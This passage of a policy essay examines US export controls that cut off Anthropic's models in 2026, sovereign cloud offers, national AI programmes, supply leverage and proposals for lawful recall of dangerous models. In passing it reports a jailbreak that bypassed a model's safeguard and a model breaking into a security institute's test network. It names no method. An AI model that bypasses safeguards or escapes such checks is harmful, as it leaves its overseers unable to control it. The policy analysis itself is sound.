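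In 2025 the large American cloud operators all offered European customers "sovereign" clouds. Christakis describes most of these offers, and Bloomberg's *SAP to Keep Microsoft EU Cloud Running If Trump Orders Shutdown* (2025) covers the last one in the table. The offers differ considerably in which source of US control they remove.

| Offer | What it changes | What remains American |
|---|---|---|
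| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Separate systems, staff and management in the EU; can run cut off from the rest of the world | Ownership, software, chips |
| Microsoft's Data Guardian and external keys | Staff in the EU oversee support access; customers can hold their own keys | Operator, ownership, software, chips |
| Microsoft 365 Local | Office software on local machines, disconnected if necessary | Software, chips |
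| Google Cloud Dedicated | A European partner, such as Thales's S3NS in France, runs the service | Software, chips |
| SAP's Delos Cloud | SAP promises to keep Microsoft's services running for government clients even under sanctions | Software, chips |

The first two mostly limit who can read the data and help little against an order to stop. Amazon's separate systems could physically keep running if somebody cut their network connection, but Amazon and Microsoft would still have to obey the US government.

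The last three are better protected, since software on machines controlled by French or German operators keeps running, though without updates, when its maker has to withdraw. The lack of updates is a nuisance for a month but a serious security risk after a year, because attackers learn of flaws that the operator cannot patch. These offers therefore suit a dispute like the one in June 2026 better than sanctions that last for years.

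Locally owned suppliers may also withdraw their services for fear of sanctions. In September 2026 ProcoliX, a Dutch supplier of cloud services and secure email, gave up its contracts with the International Criminal Court because it feared American sanctions, although Washington had not yet sanctioned the court as an institution, according to CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026). SAP has far more American business to lose than ProcoliX, so a similar threat would put it under strong pressure to break its promise to keep Microsoft's services running.

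A European government could try to use the EU's blocking statute to hold suppliers to their promises, but the EU would first have to extend the statute to the measure in question. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) casts doubt on whether this would work for banks such as ING, because a European fine rarely outweighs exclusion from dollar payments. A small hosting company with no American customers and no dollar income might obey the statute instead.

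None of these clouds would have kept Fable 5 available in June, because the order covered every destination. A sovereign cloud protects whatever the customer may lawfully run there. For AI, that means pairing the cloud with open weights or a model whose developer is outside American control.

### Contracts and manual procedures

No contract can oblige a provider to break the law, but providers sometimes stop sooner or more completely than the law requires. Computable reports that, according to Amsterdam Trade Bank's trustees, Microsoft had a month from 6 April to end its services but cut the bank off immediately. A customer could ask for a term that makes the provider continue service through any legal wind-down period, apply promptly for a licence, and hand over the customer's data in a usable format. Customers are still better off copying their data beforehand. If the bank had kept a nightly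 copy on its own disks, its trustees would not have had to sue.

A customer's legal position also depends on which law governs its contract. Nayara had bought its services from Microsoft's Indian company and claimed breach of contract under Indian arbitration law, and India does not recognise the EU's sanctions. A customer whose contract was with an Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, would have had a much weaker claim. Microsoft restored Nayara's services before the hearing, according to WorldECR (2025), but it was also talking to the EU at the time, so the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

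Working by hand avoids every legal restriction that could cut off a model, and it may be enough for a short outage, but a backlog builds up. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day and can handle all of them with a model but only 300 without it. After 18 days it is 12,600 claims behind. If it can then handle 1,200 a day, it needs another 63 days to catch up. It therefore helps to decide in advance which claims cannot wait. Staff also need practice, because people who have spent two years only checking a model's drafts will be slow to write their own.

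In *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, Bracy quotes the lawyer Brian Hengesbaugh, who advises companies to start including the loss of AI models in their continuity plans. For most small firms, this will mean having a second account, a copy of their data and a page of instructions for working without the model.

### What a state can buy

A government has the same choices on a larger scale, and unlike a company, it can also negotiate with the government that controls the model. Woodward and Rogoyski propose a layered strategy. A state would negotiate guarantees of access, run models on infrastructure it controls, keep open weights as a hedge, share facilities with its neighbours, train and retain skilled people, and keep fixing the basic security weaknesses that most attackers still use to get in.

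They leave out training a frontier model, because the price keeps rising. The cost of the hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, a run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130–180 megawatts of power. A state that paid for one run would need several times as much money the next year, and it would also need researchers whom the leading laboratories pay extremely well.

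Better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so matching a two-year-old model takes about an eighth of the computing it originally did. A determined state could therefore build a model as capable as those released a year earlier.

Running a model costs much less than developing one. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national inference capacity for government and critical infrastructure would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, depending on how much government work it must support. They put adapting an open-weight model to a national language at single-digit millions, and a team able to test models independently at tens of millions a year. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but even if they were off by several times, running a model would still cost much less than developing one.

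#### What national programmes have bought so far

The Sovereign AI Index, which the think tank CNAS published in April 2026, tracks such programmes. By its count, the United States and China produced all 50 of the top-ranked models. The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for over two-thirds of the investment that other countries have disclosed. About 70 per cent of the projects have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American, which suggests that more than half of all "sovereign" projects depend on an American company. The index concludes that a country that builds its own data centres to avoid American clouds mostly shifts its exposure to other American technology, usually chips.

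| Programme | What it is buying | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models; plans for a 5-gigawatt campus | American chips; agreed limits on work with China |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned for data centres and Arabic models | American technology rules |
| European Union | Four or five sites of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips; electricity at about twice the US price |
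| India | Sarvam models in Indian languages | Foreign capital and chips |
| Japan | Selected domestic models and computing as a fallback | Global supply chains |
| Kenya | Data centres on geothermal power | Foreign platforms and hardware |
| United Kingdom | Twenty times more public computing by 2030; model testing | Access to American frontier models |

Heavy spending has not made the Emirates independent. They have reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but they got close to the frontier by accepting American export conditions. Britain's largest public AI computer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, and a single frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Still, 5 megawatts would power about 3,500 H100s with their servers and cooling, or more than 50 copies of Kimi K3 at Moonshot's minimum hardware configuration. Isambard is far too small to train a rival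 to GPT-6, but it would be a respectable emergency reserve for British ministries if the government decided beforehand whose work came first.

Christakis objects to going much further. If every country built its own complete system, each would pay the same fixed costs and still need software updates and security warnings from abroad. Isolation could even make them easier to attack, because patches would arrive later. This is a good argument against rebuilding everything at home, but a weaker one against keeping a stored model and a few thousand chips alongside the foreign services a country uses every day.

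The Anthropic episode also led to calls in Europe to do without such models. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, calls this counterproductive as immediate security advice, since European hospitals and banks need the best tools for finding flaws. He also argues that Washington was not targeting Europe, since Americans lost the models too, and that officials probably restricted foreigners because export law was the only tool available. If he is right, allies have some hope of negotiating an exemption, because nobody in Washington needed to cut them off.

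A state cannot create such guarantees for itself. Woodward and Rogoyski want them to include published criteria, advance consultation, exceptions for allies and some remedy if access ends. Canada's experience shows that they have to come from the US government. Anthropic granted Canada access to Mythos in early June 2026, according to BetaKit's *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models puts control over AI*, but the Commerce Department's letter ended that access within days. Anthropic had kept its side of the arrangement, but the US government had never been party to it.

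## Whether control of supply gives governments lasting leverage

Canada lost access to Mythos because of a dispute in Washington that did not involve it. The United States can interrupt other countries' use of AI, but that ability alone does not give it leverage. A government has leverage when it can get what it wants by threatening to cut someone off. The leverage lasts only if the threat still works after the other side has had time to prepare.

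The argument that control of supply brings lasting leverage has five premises:

1. A few suppliers provide something that many countries need.
2. The government's law reaches those suppliers.
3. Replacing them takes years.
4. The target believes that the government will carry out its threat.
5. Giving in costs the target less than leaving.

If any of them fails, the target can ignore the threat, wait it out or go elsewhere.

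### How a hub becomes a chokepoint

The theory behind this argument comes from *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which starts from the way networks grow. When a new bank joins the messaging system that other banks already use, the system becomes more attractive to the next bank. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs, many of them in the United States. A government with power over a hub can watch the traffic (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect").

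To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a government needs an institution that can give the hub orders. In finance, the United States has the Treasury's sanctions office, and the United States and its allies could together cut banks off from SWIFT, the main system for messages between banks. American agencies collected intelligence from the internet's hubs, but no American institution could make internet companies cut off another country. Farrell and Newman therefore expected the United States to use the chokepoint effect in finance but not on the internet.

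Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI and see the June order as closing a chokepoint. If they are right, the "is informed" letter gave Washington the kind of power over AI services it had lacked over the internet.

### Testing the premises

#### Concentrated supply

Chips fit the first premise well, since Nvidia far outproduces Huawei and itself depends on TSMC's factories.

Models fit it less well because they lack the network effect that holds banks in SWIFT. A bank that leaves SWIFT loses contact with the banks that stay, but a law firm can replace Claude without being cut off from firms that still use it. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 per cent of the traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 and about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter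 is a service for switching between models, so its customers probably change models more readily than a hospital or a ministry would, but the figures still show that many developers can switch.

The most capable models are still American, so the US government has leverage mainly over users who need the very best model.

The American lead also depends on foreigners. More than two-thirds of the top AI researchers working in the United States trained abroad, according to a count by the research group MacroPolo that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite. An order that locks foreign staff out of their own company's model, as the June order did at first, could weaken the supplier that gives the government its leverage.

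#### Legal reach

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. An inspector can check a machine's serial number and visit the warehouse, but a hosted model has no inventory to count. Its users can also hide their location, and an American can forward an answer to a foreigner.

This is a good objection to controls on individual users, but the government does not have to find the users if it can give orders to the provider. Anthropic disabled both models within hours, although many lawyers doubted that the order was legal.

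Poor control over users still weakens a government's leverage, because a threat works best when the government can spare those who comply. Washington can aim an order at one country's companies or internet addresses, but resellers and virtual private networks would reduce its effect. An order that cuts off everyone, including Americans, is too damaging to use as a routine threat.

#### Slow substitutes

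Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are not a permanent chokepoint. Developers can get more from the same hardware by improving their algorithms, and DeepSeek built a competitive model far more cheaply than its American rivals. Graylin and Rosenwasser add that the gap between Chinese and American models narrowed over three years as chip controls tightened.

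Even if both points are right, the controls may have had an effect. A developer with more chips can use the same efficient algorithms and pull ahead, and the gap might have narrowed faster without the controls. Even Chatham House accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources.

How long substitution takes depends on the product. A customer that has already tested an alternative can replace a model used for ordinary work in a day. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models are six to nine months behind the frontier. Huawei's chips are likely to stay years behind Nvidia's. The third premise is therefore strong for chips, fairly weak for the best models and false for most everyday uses of AI.

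#### A credible threat and a credible promise

A threat to cut off access works only if the target believes it and also believes that complying will preserve its access. A country that expects to be cut off anyway has no reason to give in. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that American leverage will last only while the gap in capability stays large and allies find the terms of access believable. In June, Washington cut off countries that had done nothing wrong, which made the threat more believable but weakened the promise that compliance would protect access.

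A threat against China is harder to believe because Beijing can retaliate. China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets, motors and weapons. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, likens American control of AI models to China's control of magnets and Iran's control of the Strait of Hormuz.

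#### The price of leaving

McKinsey estimates that local AI services can cost 10 to 30 per cent more than the alternatives, according to The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable*. Suppose a company spends €10 million a year on American AI and would lose €5 million if Washington cut it off. Switching to a local provider would cost it an extra €1–3 million a year. Switching makes financial sense only if the yearly chance of a cut-off is above 20 per cent when the extra cost is €1 million, or above 60 per cent when it is €3 million. Most companies would stay with their American provider, perhaps with a cheap backup.

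A government also considers the risk that a foreign power will use its dependence against it. Farrell and Newman expect states to remain in a network until the costs of staying exceed the benefits. They think the most likely way for the United States to lose its position is for allies to leave, because allies control important hubs or could build them. In AI, the Netherlands and Taiwan are examples of such allies.

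The United States can also give other countries more reason to keep relying on its supply. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, deny them to adversaries and defend one another against AI attacks. Other countries could join if they met its standards. Such a coalition would be harder to leave than a market where one country can act alone, but only if the United States accepted limits on cutting off its partners. Amodei's company would benefit from tighter controls on its Chinese competitors.

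### Two cases in which the pressure worked

#### The Emirates and G42

The clearest success is G42, the Abu Dhabi company at the centre of the Emirates' AI plans. It had close ties to Chinese suppliers when the United States extended its licensing rules for advanced chips to the Emirates in 2023. In December 2023 G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. By February 2024 its investment fund had sold its stakes in Chinese companies. That April, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement backed by assurances to the US and Emirati governments.

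The chips came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

All five premises held in this case. No Chinese company could supply comparable chips in such numbers, and G42 gave up much less than it stood to gain. US leverage should last for some time, because a data centre needs new chips every few years. The Emirates have some leverage too, since they promised large investments in the United States and could slow them down.

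American pressure also has limits. Graylin and Rosenwasser point out that the Emirates' K2-Think model is built on Alibaba's Qwen. The pressure removed Chinese equipment and shareholdings, which officials can check fairly easily, but it did not stop Emirati developers from building on a Chinese model that anyone can download.

#### Anthropic

The second case is Anthropic, which made its security commitments before Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Leaving was hardly an option, because an American developer cannot easily escape American law.

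But the government asked for little that Anthropic opposed. The company had already let officials test Fable 5 before launch, and Amodei had called for binding tests two days before the order. Earlier in the year, however, Anthropic had refused to give in to the Pentagon over military use of its models. The June commitments are therefore evidence that Washington can speed up an agreement with a fairly willing company, but much weaker evidence of what it could extract from an unwilling one.

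They also do not show leverage over other countries. Foreign users lost access, but Washington made no demand that they could have met to regain it.

### Cases in which leverage failed or went unused

#### The listings that Washington held back

In 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The administration then held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The news came out on 17 June 2026, five days after the order against Anthropic.

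Officials had a serious case against DeepSeek. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that the company supported China's military and intelligence operations. But listing CXMT might have done more damage than listing DeepSeek. Huawei probably relies on CXMT's memory for this year's most common Ascend chips, while DeepSeek already needed a licence to buy Nvidia's best chips.

Even unused, the threat of blacklisting may have won concessions from Beijing, though nobody has made such a trade public. In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100* (2026), a Chinese professor welcomed the restraint as a positive signal and said that blacklisting speeds up China's own development. The newspaper is state-run, so the comment is better evidence of how Beijing wanted to present the decision than of its actual calculations.

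BIS did add a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba to the list in November 2026, during trade talks. Together, the two decisions suggest that Washington can still act against individual Chinese companies but hesitates to act against a hundred at once when Beijing can retaliate.

#### The H20 and the H200

Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay below the performance limits in the export rules of October 2023. In April 2025 the US government required a licence to export it to China anyway, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, largely for unsold stock. The government reversed itself in July, and in August it agreed to license sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue.

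In December 2025 President Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. Chatham House describes the arrangement as a relaxation of controls combined with a 25 per cent tariff. The H200 scores about 15,800 on BIS's measure of computing power, nearly seven times the score of the H20 (about 2,400), which Washington had blocked eight months earlier.

Commerce Secretary Lutnick defended the H20 sales in July 2025 by saying that Chinese developers should become "addicted" to American technology. This fits the leverage argument, because a government cannot threaten to withhold something the target does not buy. But saying so in public gave Beijing a reason to refuse. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and later the H200, although the H200 is better than the available Chinese chips.

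Graylin and Rosenwasser take this as a sign that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. A simpler explanation may be that Beijing had just watched Washington cut off a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules, and wanted Chinese chipmakers to have customers. Refusing the H200 also hurt China less than it seems, because Chinese companies were renting Nvidia chips abroad and smugglers were bringing more into the country. Beijing's policy therefore reduced American leverage over the state more than it reduced Chinese developers' demand for American chips.

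The reversals also confused allies. Just Security quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, as calling it "baffling" to loosen chip controls for China while blocking allied governments from Anthropic's models.

#### Calls for independence

Foreign politicians reacted to the June order within days. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed "overreliance on certain models", according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate to succeed him, said that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight".

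Sellers of alternatives were just as quick. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised access without borders. The city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Qwen a day later. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

Graylin and Rosenwasser call all three announcements responses to the order. The marketing probably was, but large models take a long time to train, so the developers must have started work well before 12 June. The European Commission's plans for technological sovereignty may also have been under way before the order, as may the "fully sovereign" frontier model that British companies, including BAE Systems, announced that month. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, predicts that the cut-off will add to such efforts but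 casts doubt on whether they will bring real independence.

Leaders also still wanted a deal. Macron met Amodei at the G7 summit in Évian days after the order. RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive on access, but it gave little sign that France was preparing to leave. Contracts and data centres over several years will be better evidence than speeches of whether the June order was a turning point.

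### What encryption and Galileo can teach

Two older disputes suggest how countries respond when the United States controls a technology they need. Woodward and Rogoyski discuss both.

#### Encryption in the 1990s

In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. American companies sold foreigners browsers with 40-bit keys, while Americans could use 128-bit ones. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and in 1995 a researcher in France used computers at his institute to try enough of them to break a message in eight days.

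US export controls on encryption mostly failed. Researchers published encryption methods, and programmers abroad wrote their own software. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, exported it legally and scanned it back into a computer in Europe. The US government had lifted most of the restrictions by 2000.

The comparison with encryption works well for open weights, which people can also copy for almost nothing, but badly for hosted models. An encryption method fits on a few pages and runs on an ordinary computer, whereas a frontier model is a secret file, terabytes in size, that needs a rack of expensive chips. Publishing a paper about Fable 5 would not give readers the model itself. Chip controls have no counterpart in the encryption dispute, since foreigners already had the computers they needed.

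#### Galileo

The American military runs the satellite navigation system GPS and for years deliberately made its civilian signal less accurate. It stopped in 2000 but could still deny the signal in a crisis. In 2002 Europe decided to build its own system, Galileo, which offered its first services in 2016. Russia revived its GLONASS system and China built BeiDou. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars and conclude that countries will pay to duplicate a system even when an ally controls the original.

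Europe's Galileo satellites reduced American leverage even though Europeans kept using GPS, because a modern phone receives several systems at once. Countries that keep an open-weight model in reserve are trying to do the same with AI.

The analogy fails on time and cost. A navigation satellite works for a decade or more, and its signal stays just as useful throughout. A frontier model can fall behind within months, and its successor costs far more to train. Europe took 14 years to get from the decision to build its own navigation system to the first services. On that schedule, a European frontier model would be many generations late, unless Europe kept spending as fast as the leaders.

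GPS also differs from the models in ownership, because the US government owns GPS while private companies own the models. Woodward and Rogoyski think this makes assurances even less credible, because a company answers to its shareholders and its home government. But companies also have a commercial reason to lobby for their foreign customers, as the chip industry did against the AI Diffusion Rule. The American military has no such reason to keep GPS on for Europeans.

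### When a government should be able to stop a model

The power to cut off a model can also protect people. Suppose independent testers discover that a released model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards do not stop it. Most people would want somebody to be able to withdraw the model that day. A service that no government could switch off would have kept running after the June letter, but it would also keep running after an order to withdraw this dangerous model.

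Most continuity measures don't create this conflict. If a hospital moves its work to another model or does it by hand, the dangerous model still stops. Sorting customers more precisely even helps with a recall, because the provider can keep safe uses running while it blocks the rest. The conflict comes from measures that keep a particular model running despite an order to stop it. A court in Norway could still stop a Norwegian operator that held its own keys, but no government can find every downloaded copy of a model's weights or reach the copies in other countries.

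A provider can therefore keep a working off switch and still object to how a government uses it. Protection against arbitrary orders has to come from the conditions for using the switch: published grounds, evidence, a deadline and a judge. A technical design that makes the switch useless would stop arbitrary orders, but it would also block justified ones.

An order issued through an arbitrary procedure can still be right. Commerce gave Anthropic little evidence in June, but its fear about Fable 5's underlying abilities might have been justified. A provider that resists every badly explained order will sometimes resist a necessary one. It is safer for providers to comply at once and for orders to lapse unless an independent reviewer confirms them within days.

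Using control of supply as leverage makes it less useful for safety. Each time Washington withholds a model as a bargaining tactic, or appears to, foreign customers have more reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A government that wants other countries to accept its power to recall models has to use that power only for safety.

Even a perfect power to recall models would only delay the spread of their abilities. If open models really are six to nine months behind, one could match a recalled model's abilities within a year. The Stimson Center concludes that governments should focus on faster patching and stronger networks instead of tighter access. But defenders could use those months to fix the flaws that the model can find, so restricting access and strengthening defenses are less opposed than the center's article suggests.

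### Proposals for a lawful recall

American developers disagree on how much power to give the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two plans from the summer. OpenAI's plan would not let an evaluator block a model, while Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse a release. OpenAI's plan would have changed little on 12 June, because export controls would still have been the only tool for stopping a model.

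#### Amodei's plan of June 2026

Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which need certification before they carry passengers. He wanted mandatory outside tests for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply the duties to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. An agency could act if a developer had not published the required reports, if its evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. It could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

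Anthropic offers several safeguards against overreach for lawmakers to choose among. The agency might have to ask a court for every remedy except temporary measures against an imminent catastrophe. Lawmakers might also bar it from acting on its own view of the risk. It would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

With all these safeguards in place, officials could not have taken Fable 5 offline on the basis of Amazon's report alone. They would have needed an evaluator to find a catastrophic risk and then, in most cases, a judge's approval. If Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, customers would have been spared the shutdown. If it was wrong, a dangerous model could have stayed online while an evaluator studied it, unless officials could show that catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would gain from rules that make it hard to stop its models.

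#### Amodei's plan of November 2026

Amodei's second plan, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), moved the controls to an earlier stage. He asked for evaluators inside the laboratories, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic itself had delayed some training.

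The power over training would have come too late for Fable 5, which was already on sale. The resident evaluators might have helped, because they would have known the model and could have tested Amazon's technique on the Thursday, before anyone in Washington had to choose between the company's account and Amazon's.

The plan has so far met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had defended the June order, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the largest companies would shape rules that keep smaller ones out.

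*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. Such a law would have settled much of the argument in June over the Commerce Department's authority. It might also have produced a narrower order, depending on the evidence and procedure it required.

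#### Rasser's ladder

Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, wants an agency with more choices than approving a model or pulling it. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, would match the remedy to the problem:

| Finding | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
| Moderate help to attackers | Conditions on deployment, narrower access, more logging |
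| High-risk capability with safeguards that people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes |
| Acute threat to national security | Emergency order, classified review, involvement of other agencies |

The agency would have 72 hours to check an urgent claim and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish its reasons in a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and orders would lapse if it missed a deadline.

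Amazon's chief executive raised the problem on Thursday 11 June, so the review would have ended around Sunday 14 June. If the agency had found that the jailbreak was narrow, Fable 5 could have stayed online while Anthropic built the classifier that it built anyway. But the facts also fit a higher rung of the ladder, since the model had dangerous abilities and Amazon had bypassed a safeguard. Officials would have had better options with the ladder, but to choose one they would still have had to decide whether to judge Fable 5 by what the jailbreak added to existing tools or by what the model could do.

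Funding is a practical obstacle. Rasser would build the agency on CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, which has about 30 staff and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He cites an estimate that a properly equipped CAISI would need about $84 million a year.

### Capture and political abuse

The R Street Institute worries most that, now that one administration has switched off a model without publishing its criteria, any later one can do the same to a company it dislikes. It points out that the government did not restrict GPT-5.5, although the same technique worked on it. The Cato Institute (2026) also complains that nobody could have foreseen the order and that laboratories must now guess what officials will do next. Both institutes think the government should not have issued an export order in June. Without the order, Fable 5 would have stayed online, and its safety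 would have depended on Anthropic's willingness to repair it.

James Lewis of CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, goes further and doubts that the danger justified any order. He wants controls to be based on demonstrated harm. That standard would have ruled out the June letter, but it would also prevent governments from acting on a new kind of threat before the first attack. His view that AI cyber risks are mostly overstated has also become harder to defend since GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every completed run.

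Rasser responds to concerns about regulatory capture by describing what happened without an agency. A company that both competes with Anthropic and invests in it took a private report to senior officials, who acted behind closed doors. He would protect a new agency from capture with fixed, staggered terms for its leaders, public findings, competing evaluators, funding from Congress instead of industry fees, and an expiry date that forces Congress to review the agency.

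These protections guard against corporate influence better than political abuse. A president who wants to punish a developer would find a statutory recall power useful, because courts would be more likely to uphold an order based on it. But the June letter's weak legal basis did little to protect Anthropic, because the company obeyed at once and no judge ruled on the order. A clear statute with a fast hearing would probably protect a developer better than a legally doubtful power that nobody has time to challenge. For this to work, Congress would also have to stop BIS from using an "is informed" letter to get around the new procedure.

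Foreign users have another objection to these American plans, which all leave the decision with Washington. RUSI contrasts the classified threshold in the June executive order with the EU's AI Act, which publishes the legal grounds on which officials can demand access to a model and evaluate it. Rasser proposes that allied governments start by recognising one another's security tests and agree on common standards later. In June, that would have given Ottawa and Paris their own evidence to use in the argument, but Washington would still have made the decision.
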